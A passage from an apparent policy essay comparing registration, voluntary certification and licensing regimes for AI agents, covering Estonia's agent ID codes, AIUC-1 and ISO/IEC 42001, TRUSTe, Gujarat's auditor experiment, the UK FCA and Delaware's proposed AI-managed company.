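*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a three-tier framework that encourages voluntary registration by offering benefits in return. Basic registration gives an agent little more than a unique identifier. Standard registration makes the agent a new kind of legal object with defined attributes and gives those behind it legal protections, using limited liability as the incentive to register. Courts could withdraw this protection from people who abuse it, as with A-corps.

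Full registration also requires a surety bond, a guarantee that pays people with valid claims if the agent's side does not. A smart contract, a program that makes payments when set conditions are met, would hold the bond. To settle disputes, the agent would also adopt a Ricardian contract, which both people and software can read.

The bond provides money for refunds, which the other two designs may not. In the worked example, the refunds that kept the market going came to at most $50 per customer. A seller with 1,000 customers would therefore need a $50,000 bond to cover a month in which every customer claimed the maximum. Such a month is plausible for software because copies of one agent tend to fail together.

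A voluntary bond would also work a little like a certificate. A guarantor should charge less to stand behind a reliable agent, so buyers could treat a large bond as some evidence of quality. But the guarantor has to be able to judge the agent, which is the problem the buyer had in the first place. Werbach expects the information in the register to help insurers judge agents, and the resulting insurance to attract more registrations without a government mandate.

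Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration can go far enough. A careful buyer can refuse an agent without a bond, but a pedestrian harmed by one has no such choice, and a buyer of illegal goods may prefer an agent that nobody can trace. Werbach wants the register kept on a blockchain, a shared record that no single body controls. Arbel and colleagues think ordinary security software is enough, and they consider blockchain's distinctive features a drawback because the register is meant to let the state see who owns what.

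| | Hadfield | Arbel and colleagues | Werbach |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the register lists | Each agent and whoever answers for it | Companies that people own and agents run | Each agent, at one of three tiers |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, and counterparties must check | Eventually, perhaps only in high-risk fields | No |
| Who pays for harm | Legislators decide | The company, and sometimes its owners | The bond, at the top tier |

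Even the basic tier may be unnecessary for an agent that shops for a household, because Meta or OpenAI is easy to find and each purchase already goes through a payment company. The bond makes most sense for an agent that runs a business on little capital. But a voluntary scheme is weakest for these agents, because an owner who expects claims has a strong reason not to post the bond.

### Estonia's agent code

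Estonia has taken the idea furthest towards law. In June 2026 an advisory board called Eesti.ai agreed to go ahead with "AI ID codes", and Prime Minister Kristen Michal said Estonia could become the first country to create official digital identities for AI agents. Michal said it must be clear "who is acting on whose behalf with what rights" (ERR News, *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*).

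Estonia planned the codes because people often have to give an AI assistant complete access to their accounts and files before it can do anything useful. The codes would instead grant limited powers, according to The News International's *How Estonia plans to control AI agents through digital identities* (2026). *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026) similarly describes a way to let a bot act for someone without handing over that person's entire digital identity. Euronews' *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026) reports that the government intended the codes for companies as well as individuals.

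Estonia's original plan let individuals and companies register agents, with several agents per person. By October, a revised draft allowed only individuals to register, and only one agent each, until the government had seen how the system worked. The code would link the agent to its user in a shared register, where authorities could look up whom it was acting for (Daily Baltic, *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous*, 2026).

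The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, allowed 12 days for consultation on the draft law. Practitioners, state bodies and lawyers all criticised it, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости. The most damaging response came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it. No ministry had approved it by the deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that had.

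Cybernetica's technical objection is about how an agent proves who it is. Arne Ansper, a development manager at the company, told the broadcaster ERR that a registered agent would still need strong authentication and a way to sign, both about as secure as the ID card and phone-based systems that Estonians use. He warned that giving broad authority to an agent with weaker security could make the whole system less secure. An attacker who could not forge a citizen's signature might find it easier to take over the citizen's agent.

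Vahtras replied that the codes would not give AI agents identities of their own, but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. His reply addresses the fear that Estonia was about to grant software legal personality, and it differs greatly from Michal's announcement in June. It doesn't address Ansper's point, because to tell whether a person or their agent placed an order, a shop needs proof that the agent used its own code and that nobody else used that code.

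The cabinet approved the bill on November 12, but it still needs parliament's approval to become law. Teige (2026) writes in *Estonia’s Code for AI* that the bill would amend the Public Information Act, but thinks the harder question is who authorised a given action. Деловые ведомости reported in *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR trick.

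The code covers the first two of the five steps by issuing an identifier and tying it to a person. Hadfield's off-switch would also need secure proof of identity, a duty on shops to ask for it and a power to suspend. The limit of one agent per person is sensible for a pilot, but it makes the register less informative. Someone with a shopping agent and an investing agent would have to choose which to register, and agents that run businesses, whose owners a supplier is least likely to know, would stay outside the register.

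### Robocalls and the duty to refuse

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, has tried something close to Hadfield's arrangement. Since September 2021 it has required carriers to refuse calls that come directly from any voice provider missing from its Robocall Mitigation Database. To be listed, a provider must file a description of how it prevents illegal automated calls. Removal from the database cuts a provider off from other carriers' customers.

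The FCC was slow to use its power to remove providers from the list, and first did so in November 2022. In December 2024 it told 2,411 providers to correct deficient filings or explain why they should stay on the list, and in August 2025 it removed more than 1,200 at once. These removals show that a regulator can disconnect many firms without visiting any of them. They also suggest that for years carriers had been checking a list that included many firms with worthless filings.

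The effect on calls is less clear. YouMail, a company that sells call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion robocalls in 2021 and about 53 billion in 2024. Over the same period, complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half. One possible explanation is that YouMail's total includes lawful calls such as appointment reminders, which may have grown while illegal calls declined. But carriers also began authenticating callers' numbers in 2021, and the mass removals came after the period these figures cover. The figures therefore don't establish that the database reduced complaints or that it failed.

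For AI agents, the telephone case supports the narrower half of Hadfield's argument. A duty to refuse unlisted traffic is workable when a few thousand firms exchange calls and each knows who sent them. Agents will deal with far more counterparties, many of them small shops, which is a reason to put the duty on payment companies and computing providers first. The database also shows the value of checking entries when they arrive. A registrar that accepts any name and address will have to suspend many entries later, and a provider that loses one listing can try to register again as a new company.

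### When a filing needs approval

China shows how a register can become a licence while still being called a register. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, require providers with influence over public opinion to file details of their algorithms within ten working days of launching a service. Since the service is already running by then, this is close to plain registration.

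The rules for generative AI, which followed in August 2023, added a security assessment, and in practice a provider can't release a chatbot to the public until the authorities accept its filing. Hadfield mentions a draft security standard from 2024 that requires a model to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard bank "correctly". The article calls China's systems for algorithms and chatbots registration regimes, but elsewhere says this standard governs the licensing of AI models. Licensing is the better description for chatbots, since a service has to pass a test to get on the list.

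The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, reported that 302 generative AI services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Many services can therefore get approval, but the strictness of the process can't be judged from this total, because it leaves out services that failed, gave up or never applied.

Hadfield's register for advanced models would require developers to disclose what tests they had run and what they knew about the risks, but not to pass any test, and the government would keep the information confidential. The register for agents could more easily follow the Chinese pattern, because Hadfield would allow the registrar to revoke agents whose training falls short of a standard. To avoid this, a legislature could require the registrar to list anyone who supplies a verifiable name and address, and allow suspension only for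 something the agent or its owner has done. Given how many American registration and certification policies ended up as licensing, it would be wise to write these limits into the law at the start.

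## Voluntary certification: who applies, who tests and who pays the tester

In the worked example, a certificate that was assumed to be accurate did as well as a licence. In practice, a certificate's accuracy depends on which developers apply and whether the tester can afford to fail them.

### Who applies

A certificate sorts good agents from bad ones only if passing is cheaper for the good ones. Suppose a certificate would add $100,000 to a developer's profit, before the cost of getting it. A developer with a reliable agent can pass by spending $60,000 on fees and engineering, while a developer with a careless agent would have to spend $150,000 rebuilding it. Only the first developer applies, so buyers can trust the certificate. If the tester accepts a questionnaire instead, both developers can pass for $10,000, so both apply and buyers can't tell the agents apart. If the test is so elaborate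 that passing costs even the first developer $110,000, neither applies.

A lax mark can also be worse than useless. A famous shop gains little from a mark because customers already trust it, but an unknown shop with something to hide may gain a lot. If the mark costs $10,000 and is worth $5,000 to the famous shop and $100,000 to the unknown one, only the unknown shop will buy it.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, apply the sorting idea to AI agents that work inside a user's account, such as by logging in to an online store as the customer. Under their proposal, a store could not turn away a certified agent merely because it is software, but could refuse an uncertified one. Providers differ in how cheaply they can make an agent safe, and the paper derives an efficiency cutoff above which providers get certified.

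In the paper's illustrative example, cutting an agent's expected risk from 0.15 to 0.03 takes two units of investment, which cost a provider 2.4 divided by its efficiency. If certified access is worth an extra 0.80, providers with an efficiency of 3 or more will apply, because 2.4 / 3 = 0.80. A flat cost of 0.20 for forms and delays raises the cutoff to 4. Providers between 3 and 4 then stay out, even though the safety investment alone would have been worthwhile for them.

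Zhang and Xu warn that a certificate can become a barrier to entry if it is needlessly costly or opaque, or if a platform controls it without review. The platform knows its own systems best, but it may sell a competing assistant. Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant, went to court in 2025 to keep the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent out of its store. Government certifiers would have less reason to favour one company, but might update their tests too slowly. Where platforms compete with agents, Zhang and Xu lean towards independent auditors under public oversight, with published standards and a right of appeal.

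The cutoff result is weaker than it seems, because its proof assumes that the net gain from certification rises with a provider's efficiency. That is close to assuming that the certificate separates efficient providers from inefficient ones. In the paper's simulated shopping market, certification cuts the value lost under platform control from 20.2% of the attainable total to 9.6%. Nearly all of that gain comes from providers investing more once they are sure of access, and hardly any from lower risk. The parameters are illustrative, so the simulation doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real market. A certificate like this is also only partly voluntary, because an agent that the large platforms refuse has few other places to trade.

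On the early web, certification failed badly at sorting trustworthy sites from untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal among roughly half a million popular ones. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each web form its own email address and counted the junk mail that arrived, and installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. By these tests, 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of the sites without it.

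Popularity did not explain the gap, and the gap remained when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail. One seal holder was Direct Revenue, whose advertising software could install itself without consent and pose as a printer driver to avoid removal.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an early version came out, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn the seal and that every certified site had needed to change something first. Both claims can be true without making the seal a good guide. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy and did not limit how much email a site sent or what its downloads did, so SiteAdvisor was testing for things that TRUSTe had never promised. (Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.) But the seal was a poor sign of honest business in general, which is how users seem to have read it.

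Enforcement was also weak. TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' own assessments and had revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised, and the company settled.

Edelman found no untrustworthy sites among the seal's 28 members in January 1998, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were untrustworthy. Every site was judged by its later conduct, so the figures for the early years are approximate. Edelman's explanation is that users learn slowly, so once honest early members had given the seal a good name, worse sites could profit from it for years.

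A rival, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Three of its 287 sites failed SiteAdvisor's tests. About seven would have failed at the rate for uncertified sites, but the difference could be due to chance. BBBOnLine issued 631 certificates, built up a backlog, and eventually closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

### Who pays the tester

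TRUSTe earned a fee only when it certified a site. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had a similar incentive, which researchers changed in an experiment.

In 1996 Gujarat began requiring its dirtiest plants to choose and pay private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false readings could lose its certificate. But the going rate for an audit, about 24,000 rupees, was less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples properly.

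In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's regulator to change the audit rules for about half of 473 plants for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineers rechecked a random fifth of the readings without notice. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

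Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely put a plant's reading below the legal limit. For particulates, the fine matter in smoke, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new rules cut false reports of plants below the limit by 80%. Emissions from plants under the new rules also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants reduced theirs the most.

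Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. The dishonest reporting therefore came mostly from the old rules, and a certifier could not have fixed it just by hiring more honest people.

The experiment made all its changes at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can still take a bribe, and if plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in work. These audits were also compulsory, and the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, whereas a voluntary certifier can only withhold its mark. For AI agents, voluntary certification should therefore reproduce the gain in auditors' honesty better than it reproduces the equivalent of the fall in emissions, because a developer who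 fails an honest test may go on trading without the certificate.

A similar scheme for AI agents would pool applicants' fees, assign testers at random and have a second tester repeat a fifth of the tests. Gujarat's scheme nearly doubled the price of an audit, but repeating a test on software should cost much less than sending engineers back to a textile plant, provided the second tester gets the same version of the agent.

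### How high to set the bar

The online marketplace eBay certifies sellers itself by giving them a badge, which it made much harder to get in 2009. The old Powerseller badge went to sellers with enough monthly sales and good feedback. The new Top Rated badge also required at least 100 transactions and $3,000 of sales over a year, with very few low ratings or disputes. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to about 4%.

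In *Raising the Bar*, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) used eBay's internal records to study what happened next in some 400 product categories. They applied the new rules to the old badge-holders to predict what share would lose the badge in each category. The predictions ranged from under 10% to as many as half. They compared categories where many sellers lost the badge with those where few did. They measured a seller's quality by the share of all transactions that earned positive feedback, which is more informative than the public score, on which the typical seller had 100%.

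The stricter badge attracted more new sellers rather than discouraging them. In the first three months, a category with a 10% larger drop in badged sellers had 1.2% more entrants relative to the sellers already there. The increase in entrants faded after six months, but their average quality remained higher through the first year.

The paper's explanation is that raising the requirements for a badge changes which sellers lack one. When the requirements are low, buyers assume that a seller without a badge is poor. When they rise, decent sellers join the group without badges, so buyers become less suspicious of beginners in that group. The best sellers also gain, because their badge is now rarer. Only the sellers in the middle, who no longer qualify, lose. Relative prices moved in line with this explanation, falling for sellers who lost the badge and rising for those who kept it and those who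 had never had it.

The account also predicts more very good and very bad entrants and fewer in between. *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), a summary by the American Economic Association, reports more entry at both ends. In the 2019 draft, however, only the improvement among the best fifth of entrants is statistically significant, so the increase in very bad entrants is less certain. Most established sellers did not improve in response; only those who lost the badge and regained it within three months clearly did. Hui and colleagues estimate the gain to consumers at roughly 2%, using what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

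The badge also came with a 20% discount on eBay's fees and a better place in search results, so sellers had reasons to want it beyond the information it gave buyers. About 87% of the "entrants" were existing eBay sellers moving into a new category, which makes them more like Meta adding a travel agent to Muse than a start-up launching its first product.

eBay ran this certificate itself, and it seems to have worked reasonably well, although Zhang and Xu warn against certification by platforms. It probably helped that eBay earns its money from other people's sales, so it has little reason to keep good sellers out, and that it can see disputes that no outside tester could. A store that offers its own shopping agent has the same data but more reason to keep good rival agents out.

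A lower certification standard is sometimes better. Xiang Hui, who co-wrote the paper, told the AEA that a ride-hailing company might want one because passengers need an adequate driver more than an exceptional one. A lower standard could also suit an agent that does a routine task such as reordering printer paper.

### The certificates now on offer

eBay later faced another choice, between certifying what sellers do and certifying how things turn out for buyers. Hui, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Designing Quality Certificates*, describe the trade-off. Outcomes such as customer ratings matter more to buyers, but luck affects them, and a seller who can lose a badge through bad luck has less reason to try. In 2016 eBay dropped most consumer reports from its criteria and relied more on direct measures.

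Certificates for AI differ along similar lines. ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2023, covers how a company manages its AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and whether it tests its systems. AIUC-1, which the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, covers particular agents and how they behave in tests.

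| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | The company's management of AI | Chosen agents and their safeguards |
| Must an agent reach a set score? | No | Yes |
| Technical tests by the certifier | None prescribed | Every quarter |
| Who approves the auditors | National accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| How often the standard changes | Probably every five years | Every quarter |

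*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares how the standards treat an agent's inventions, such as a made-up refund policy that a shop's agent promises to a customer. ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention them. It requires the company to define and document how it verifies its systems, but lets the company choose the method and the pass mark. AIUC-1 prescribes safeguards, such as filters that check an answer against its source, and requires the agent to pass an outside test. Three of the report's authors, including its lead author, work for AIUC, a conflict of interest that the report discloses.

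Like a business licence, a management certificate stays valid when the agent's model changes. It also covers matters that testing an agent cannot check, such as who responds when something goes wrong. But a company with perfectly documented procedures can still sell an agent that loses its customers' money.

STAR for AI, from an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, falls between these two. It sets out detailed technical controls, mainly for cybersecurity, but does not require a particular score. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework is guidance, and nobody can be certified against it.

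To get certified under AIUC-1, a company chooses which of its agents to submit. AIUC's staff look for gaps and help to close them, and the process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The standard has more than 50 controls, which cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and harm to society. An outside firm audits the company once a year. The audit firm Schellman was the first to do this work, and BSI offers it too, through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The Cloud Security Alliance lists certified companies in its public registry, so buyers can check a company's claim to be certified.

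ISO/IEC 42001 has more layers of supervision. The American accreditation body ANAB began approving certifiers for it in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba. India's accreditation board, NABCB, now reviews certifiers' documents against ISO/IEC 42006, a separate standard written for certifiers, as its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) sets out. Bodies outside the scheme therefore check the certifiers, although the certifiers examine how an organization manages AI rather than the AI itself.

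AIUC-1 has no such outside body. Security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The company seeking certification picks its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did. It also decides what counts as an agent and which one to submit, so the certificate may cover a different agent from the one on sale. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

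The people quoted in a certification announcement can all have something to gain from the certificate's success, as they did when Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, earned AIUC-1 for its agents. The company's announcement quoted praise from the head of Schellman and a co-founder of AIUC, and noted that auditors can use Fieldguide's platform to carry out AIUC-1 audits. This doesn't mean that the agents are bad.

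AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent fails. This is a better answer than TRUSTe had, but its strength depends on how many certified companies also buy the insurance and how much of each loss AIUC bears rather than passing to other insurers. When a failure occurs at a certified but uninsured company, AIUC loses only some reputation, and Edelman's figures suggest that reputation can take years to reflect such failures. Assigning auditors at random would be an inexpensive improvement.

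Neither certificate shows whether an investing agent trades well, which is what a buyer most wants to know. AIUC-1 tests whether an agent resists manipulation and stays within its limits, but an agent can do both and still trade badly.

### Insurers who ask for tests

Certificates attract few serious applicants if buyers ignore them. Insurers could create a reason to apply by charging more to cover agents that have not passed a test, or by refusing to cover them. They have done this before. In 1894, American property insurers worried about electrical fires founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test equipment. No law required manufacturers to use UL, but insurers and shops came to expect its mark. Building codes later required some products, such as fire sprinklers, to be approved by UL or a similar tester.

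Trout and colleagues want insurers to repeat this with AI agents. They cite a device that cuts the power when wiring starts to spark. UL issued a standard for it in 1996, and the American electrical code required it in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failures fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though much else about houses changed in those years, so the decline can't all be attributed to the device. In this case a voluntary mark also became a legal requirement, as many certificates for workers did.

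For now, many insurers are limiting their exposure to AI. Since January 2026, standard American policy forms have let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the exclusion forms insurers have filed. Specialist AI policies are available, with limits of up to $50 million. Insurers have little past data to price from, and it goes out of date quickly. They also fear paying thousands of claims at once, because three companies supply the models behind over 80% of deployments.

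Trout and colleagues answer that insurers can use test scores in place of a long claims record. They note that nuclear insurers priced accidents well by the 1970s with very little data, helped by engineers' inspections of the plants. That is encouraging, though nuclear plants, unlike AI agents, stay in one place and change slowly. Their answer to simultaneous failures is less developed. They propose research, better catastrophe models and, for the worst cases, government support.

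A venture with little to lose can easily skip insurance, just as it can skip a voluntary bond, unless its suppliers or payment company require cover. Insurance also protects a firm only against claims that somebody can bring. If a hundred trading agents help start a sell-off and no court holds their users liable, the insurers pay nothing and have no reason to test agents for that risk.

### Protection from lawsuits

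A legislature could instead encourage certification by protecting certified developers from some lawsuits. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that government authorise several private bodies to certify the developers of the most advanced AI. Developers could opt in, and those who met the body's standard of care would be protected from tort claims (civil suits for harm) when a customer misuses their system. The bodies would certify the whole company rather than its individual models, because the models change almost weekly.

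The obvious objection is that victims could go uncompensated. Suppose a swindler uses a certified developer's agent to cheat a florist out of $20,000 and then spends the money. The florist can still sue the swindler, who has nothing, but can no longer sue the developer. The developer also has less reason to take precautions beyond those the certificate requires. Ball answers that developers would, in return, meet a higher standard than the law now demands. The protection would cover only misuse by others, and it would not extend to reckless or grossly negligent developers. How good a bargain this is depends on how often victims like the florist would otherwise win against developers. If such suits mostly fail, the public gives up little, but developers have little reason to opt in.

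The proposal leaves a large gap for agents that act in markets. If an investing agent misreads its instructions and buys the wrong shares, nobody has misused it, so the protection would not apply. Robinhood would not benefit from the protection either, because it is a deployer.

California considered a similar law. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in suits over personal injury or property damage. The bill stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee that May.

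Without such a law, Trout and colleagues expect American judges to treat certification as only one piece of evidence and to go on weighing the cost of each further precaution against the harm it would have prevented. The paperwork from an audit may help the defence more than the certificate does. Trout and colleagues also warn that a legislature that writes a standard into law too early may be stuck with a bad one.

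### Competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, go further in their proposal for regulatory markets. The state would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Unlike under voluntary certification, AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, but they could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the state would check their results. Trout and colleagues describe a voluntary version, in which the state licenses private verifiers and the maker of a product that passes is legally presumed to have taken proper care.

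Critics of both versions expect companies to choose the most lenient regulator. The usual reply is that the state can take away a lenient regulator's licence, and Ball relies on the same threat to keep certifiers honest. That threat was not enough in Gujarat, where the state licensed the auditors and could strike them off, but more than a quarter of their audits still contained false passes. The audits improved under a combination of checks on the auditors' readings, fixed pay and an end to the plants' choice of auditor.

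A regulatory market can easily adopt the Gujarat experiment's checks by having the state retest a random sample of approved agents and publish each regulator's error rate. Adopting the random assignment as well would mean giving up competition, which is the market's main attraction. The experiment made all its changes at once, so it doesn't show whether retests alone would be enough.

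## Prior licensing: how an agent is examined, admitted and watched

Because a licensing authority can keep an agent out of the market, it must make decisions that a private certifier can leave to buyers. It must decide who holds the licence, what the examination covers, whether the licence stays valid when the software changes, and when to withdraw it.

Britain, Delaware and Utah have each taken a different route. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on November 24 and told technology companies that some AI agents will need its authorisation, the British term for a financial licence. Delaware has a draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), for an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) that an agent would manage from day to day. In Utah, an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne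 prescriptions without a doctor's visit under a state pilot that began on October 5, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Prescribing is very different from household shopping, but Utah has let software do part of a licensed profession's work and has set out in writing how supervision will loosen.

| | FCA authorisation | Delaware AIC | Utah acne pilot |
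|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets permission | The firm behind the agent | A company that an agent manages | Nolla Health, for one AI service |
| What the permission covers | Particular financial services | Any lawful business except banking | A short list of topical treatments |
| Checks after admission | Continuing supervision of the firm | An activity log and a 30-month limit | Physician review that loosens after 100 and 500 patients |
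| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Draft bill | Under way |

### Who holds the licence

The FCA licenses firms. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, explains that a company reaches the legal boundary when its agent goes from giving information to acting, for example by moving money, arranging loans or making investment decisions. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, lists payment services, financial promotions, authorised information services, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may need authorisation. Meta could probably let Muse compare sofa prices without involving the FCA, but if Muse began to arrange loans to pay for the sofas, Meta might be credit broking.

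A company can't avoid the licensing requirement by calling itself a technology provider, because Parliament based the requirement on activities. It may also start a regulated activity without meaning to. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes an app that starts by presenting financial information and later gains functions that bring it under regulation. This change is harder to spot when an agent knows about its user's circumstances. A general explanation of index funds is usually unregulated, but if the agent knows the user's salary, debts and retirement date, the same explanation could become a recommendation, which may count as advice. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation is a crime, and the customer can usually get out of the contract and recover the money.

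A bank that already has the right permissions doesn't need another licence for each agent. The bank and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the AI. Albu reports that the FCA expects them to understand how autonomous the system is and to control its risks in real time. So there is always a named firm to complain to, usually one with money. The weakness is that the FCA may know very little about the agent, even if it knows the bank well.

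In July the FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance warned that agents would raise questions of authorisation, outsourcing and accountability, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI driven change* (2026). The FCA has since worked with the competition, data protection and communications regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of October 30, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), sets out how existing law applies to personal agents.

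Several companies usually contribute to one agent, so the four regulators have considered how to divide control of it among those companies. The model's provider would monitor the model and keep emergency controls, the company that builds a system on the model would adapt those controls, and the deployer would oversee the agent in use. This division would not excuse any of them, as Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports that no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence. Firms that took part in a DRCF series on agents asked for tiers of liability and an "issuer of record", presumably one firm that answers for the agent whatever its suppliers did.

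A licence for firms works only if they recognise that they need one. In a letter to ministers on November 16, DRCF (2026) set out what the regulators expect of companies that bring personal agents to market. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the DRCF's complaint that engagement "has not been consistently early or open". Loosemore also criticises ministers for not saying how agents should deal with public services. An agent that fills in someone's benefits claim may carry out no regulated financial activity, in which case the FCA could not stop it from entering the market, however badly it did the job.

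An authority could license the model instead. The health economist Alon Bergman thinks this is the wrong level for medicine, because the risk depends on where and how a clinic uses the model. The same model can write a birthday poem and suggest a dose of insulin. Licensing each user's agent would mean more than 10 million licences for Muse in North America alone, all for agents with the same software.

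### Delaware's company with an agent in charge

Delaware would give permission to a company built around the agent, called an AIC. The design comes from a partnership led by the AI company Norm Ai, whose chief executive describes it in *Fortune* with Delaware's secretary of state (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). An AIC could own property, take on debts and go to court in its own name. Its single member, a person or an organisation, would have to keep it adequately funded, and the AIC would have to log its activities.

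AICs would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can relax its usual rules. A committee would decide which companies to admit. Its members would be Delaware's chief justice, attorney general and secretary of state, the head of the state's AI Commission, and some outside lawyers and technologists. Each AIC would have to tell its counterparties that it is a test entity and that the state does not endorse it. It would also have to tell them when the test ends and how to complain. The programme would end after 30 months. Delaware News quotes state senator Stephanie Hansen as hoping that such a trial will put Delaware ahead of other states.

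Although the committee can refuse an applicant, this is only partly a licence, because an owner can let an agent run a business through an ordinary company instead of an AIC. Andon Labs' ventures already work this way, and Nay has argued that the law of several states does not clearly forbid it. Admission would mainly protect the member from the company's debts and let applicants ask the committee to exempt them from any Delaware regulation or licensing rule, according to Spotlight Delaware. The arrangement is closer to Werbach's offer of legal protection in return for registration than to a ban on unlicensed agents.

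Representative James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, objects to the protection from debts because he says the AIC would help owners escape liability when their agents behave recklessly. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Comer wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on October 26 to ask for documents, and warned that the investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026) reports a second concern, that opaque interests may be using these initiatives to capture regulation and keep out competitors.

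Every limited liability company already protects its owners, but limited liability doesn't normally protect people from claims over their own negligence. The AIC would close that gap. Suppose a shop with $50,000 of capital sells a heater after a supplier has warned that it can catch fire, and a customer's house burns down, at a cost of $400,000. The customer may be able to sue a human manager who ignored the warning, as well as the company. If an AI agent ignored it, there may be no negligent human to sue, and the customer would then collect at most $50,000 and bear at least $350,000 of the loss.

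Under the draft, the member can still lose protection for fraud, wilful lawbreaking, failing to fund the company, or allowing activities that the member knew or should have known were outside its stated purpose. None of these exceptions covers the heater if the shop's purpose was selling heaters and it had the required capital. Comer's objection therefore seems right about ordinary carelessness, though much depends on the capital the committee requires. Requiring insurance against claims of this size would answer most of the objection. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, also considers the protection too generous and says its supporters have not justified it well enough, according to TechSpot.

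Delaware has a financial interest too. Corporate taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. The secretary of state, who would sit on the admissions committee, has pointed to the fees that AICs could generate. Outsiders may also struggle to check the committee's work, because the draft would exempt many company submissions from the state's freedom of information law. No legislator had introduced the bill as of November 19, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Its supporters will probably introduce it in 2027, and it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

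### Examining an agent like a doctor

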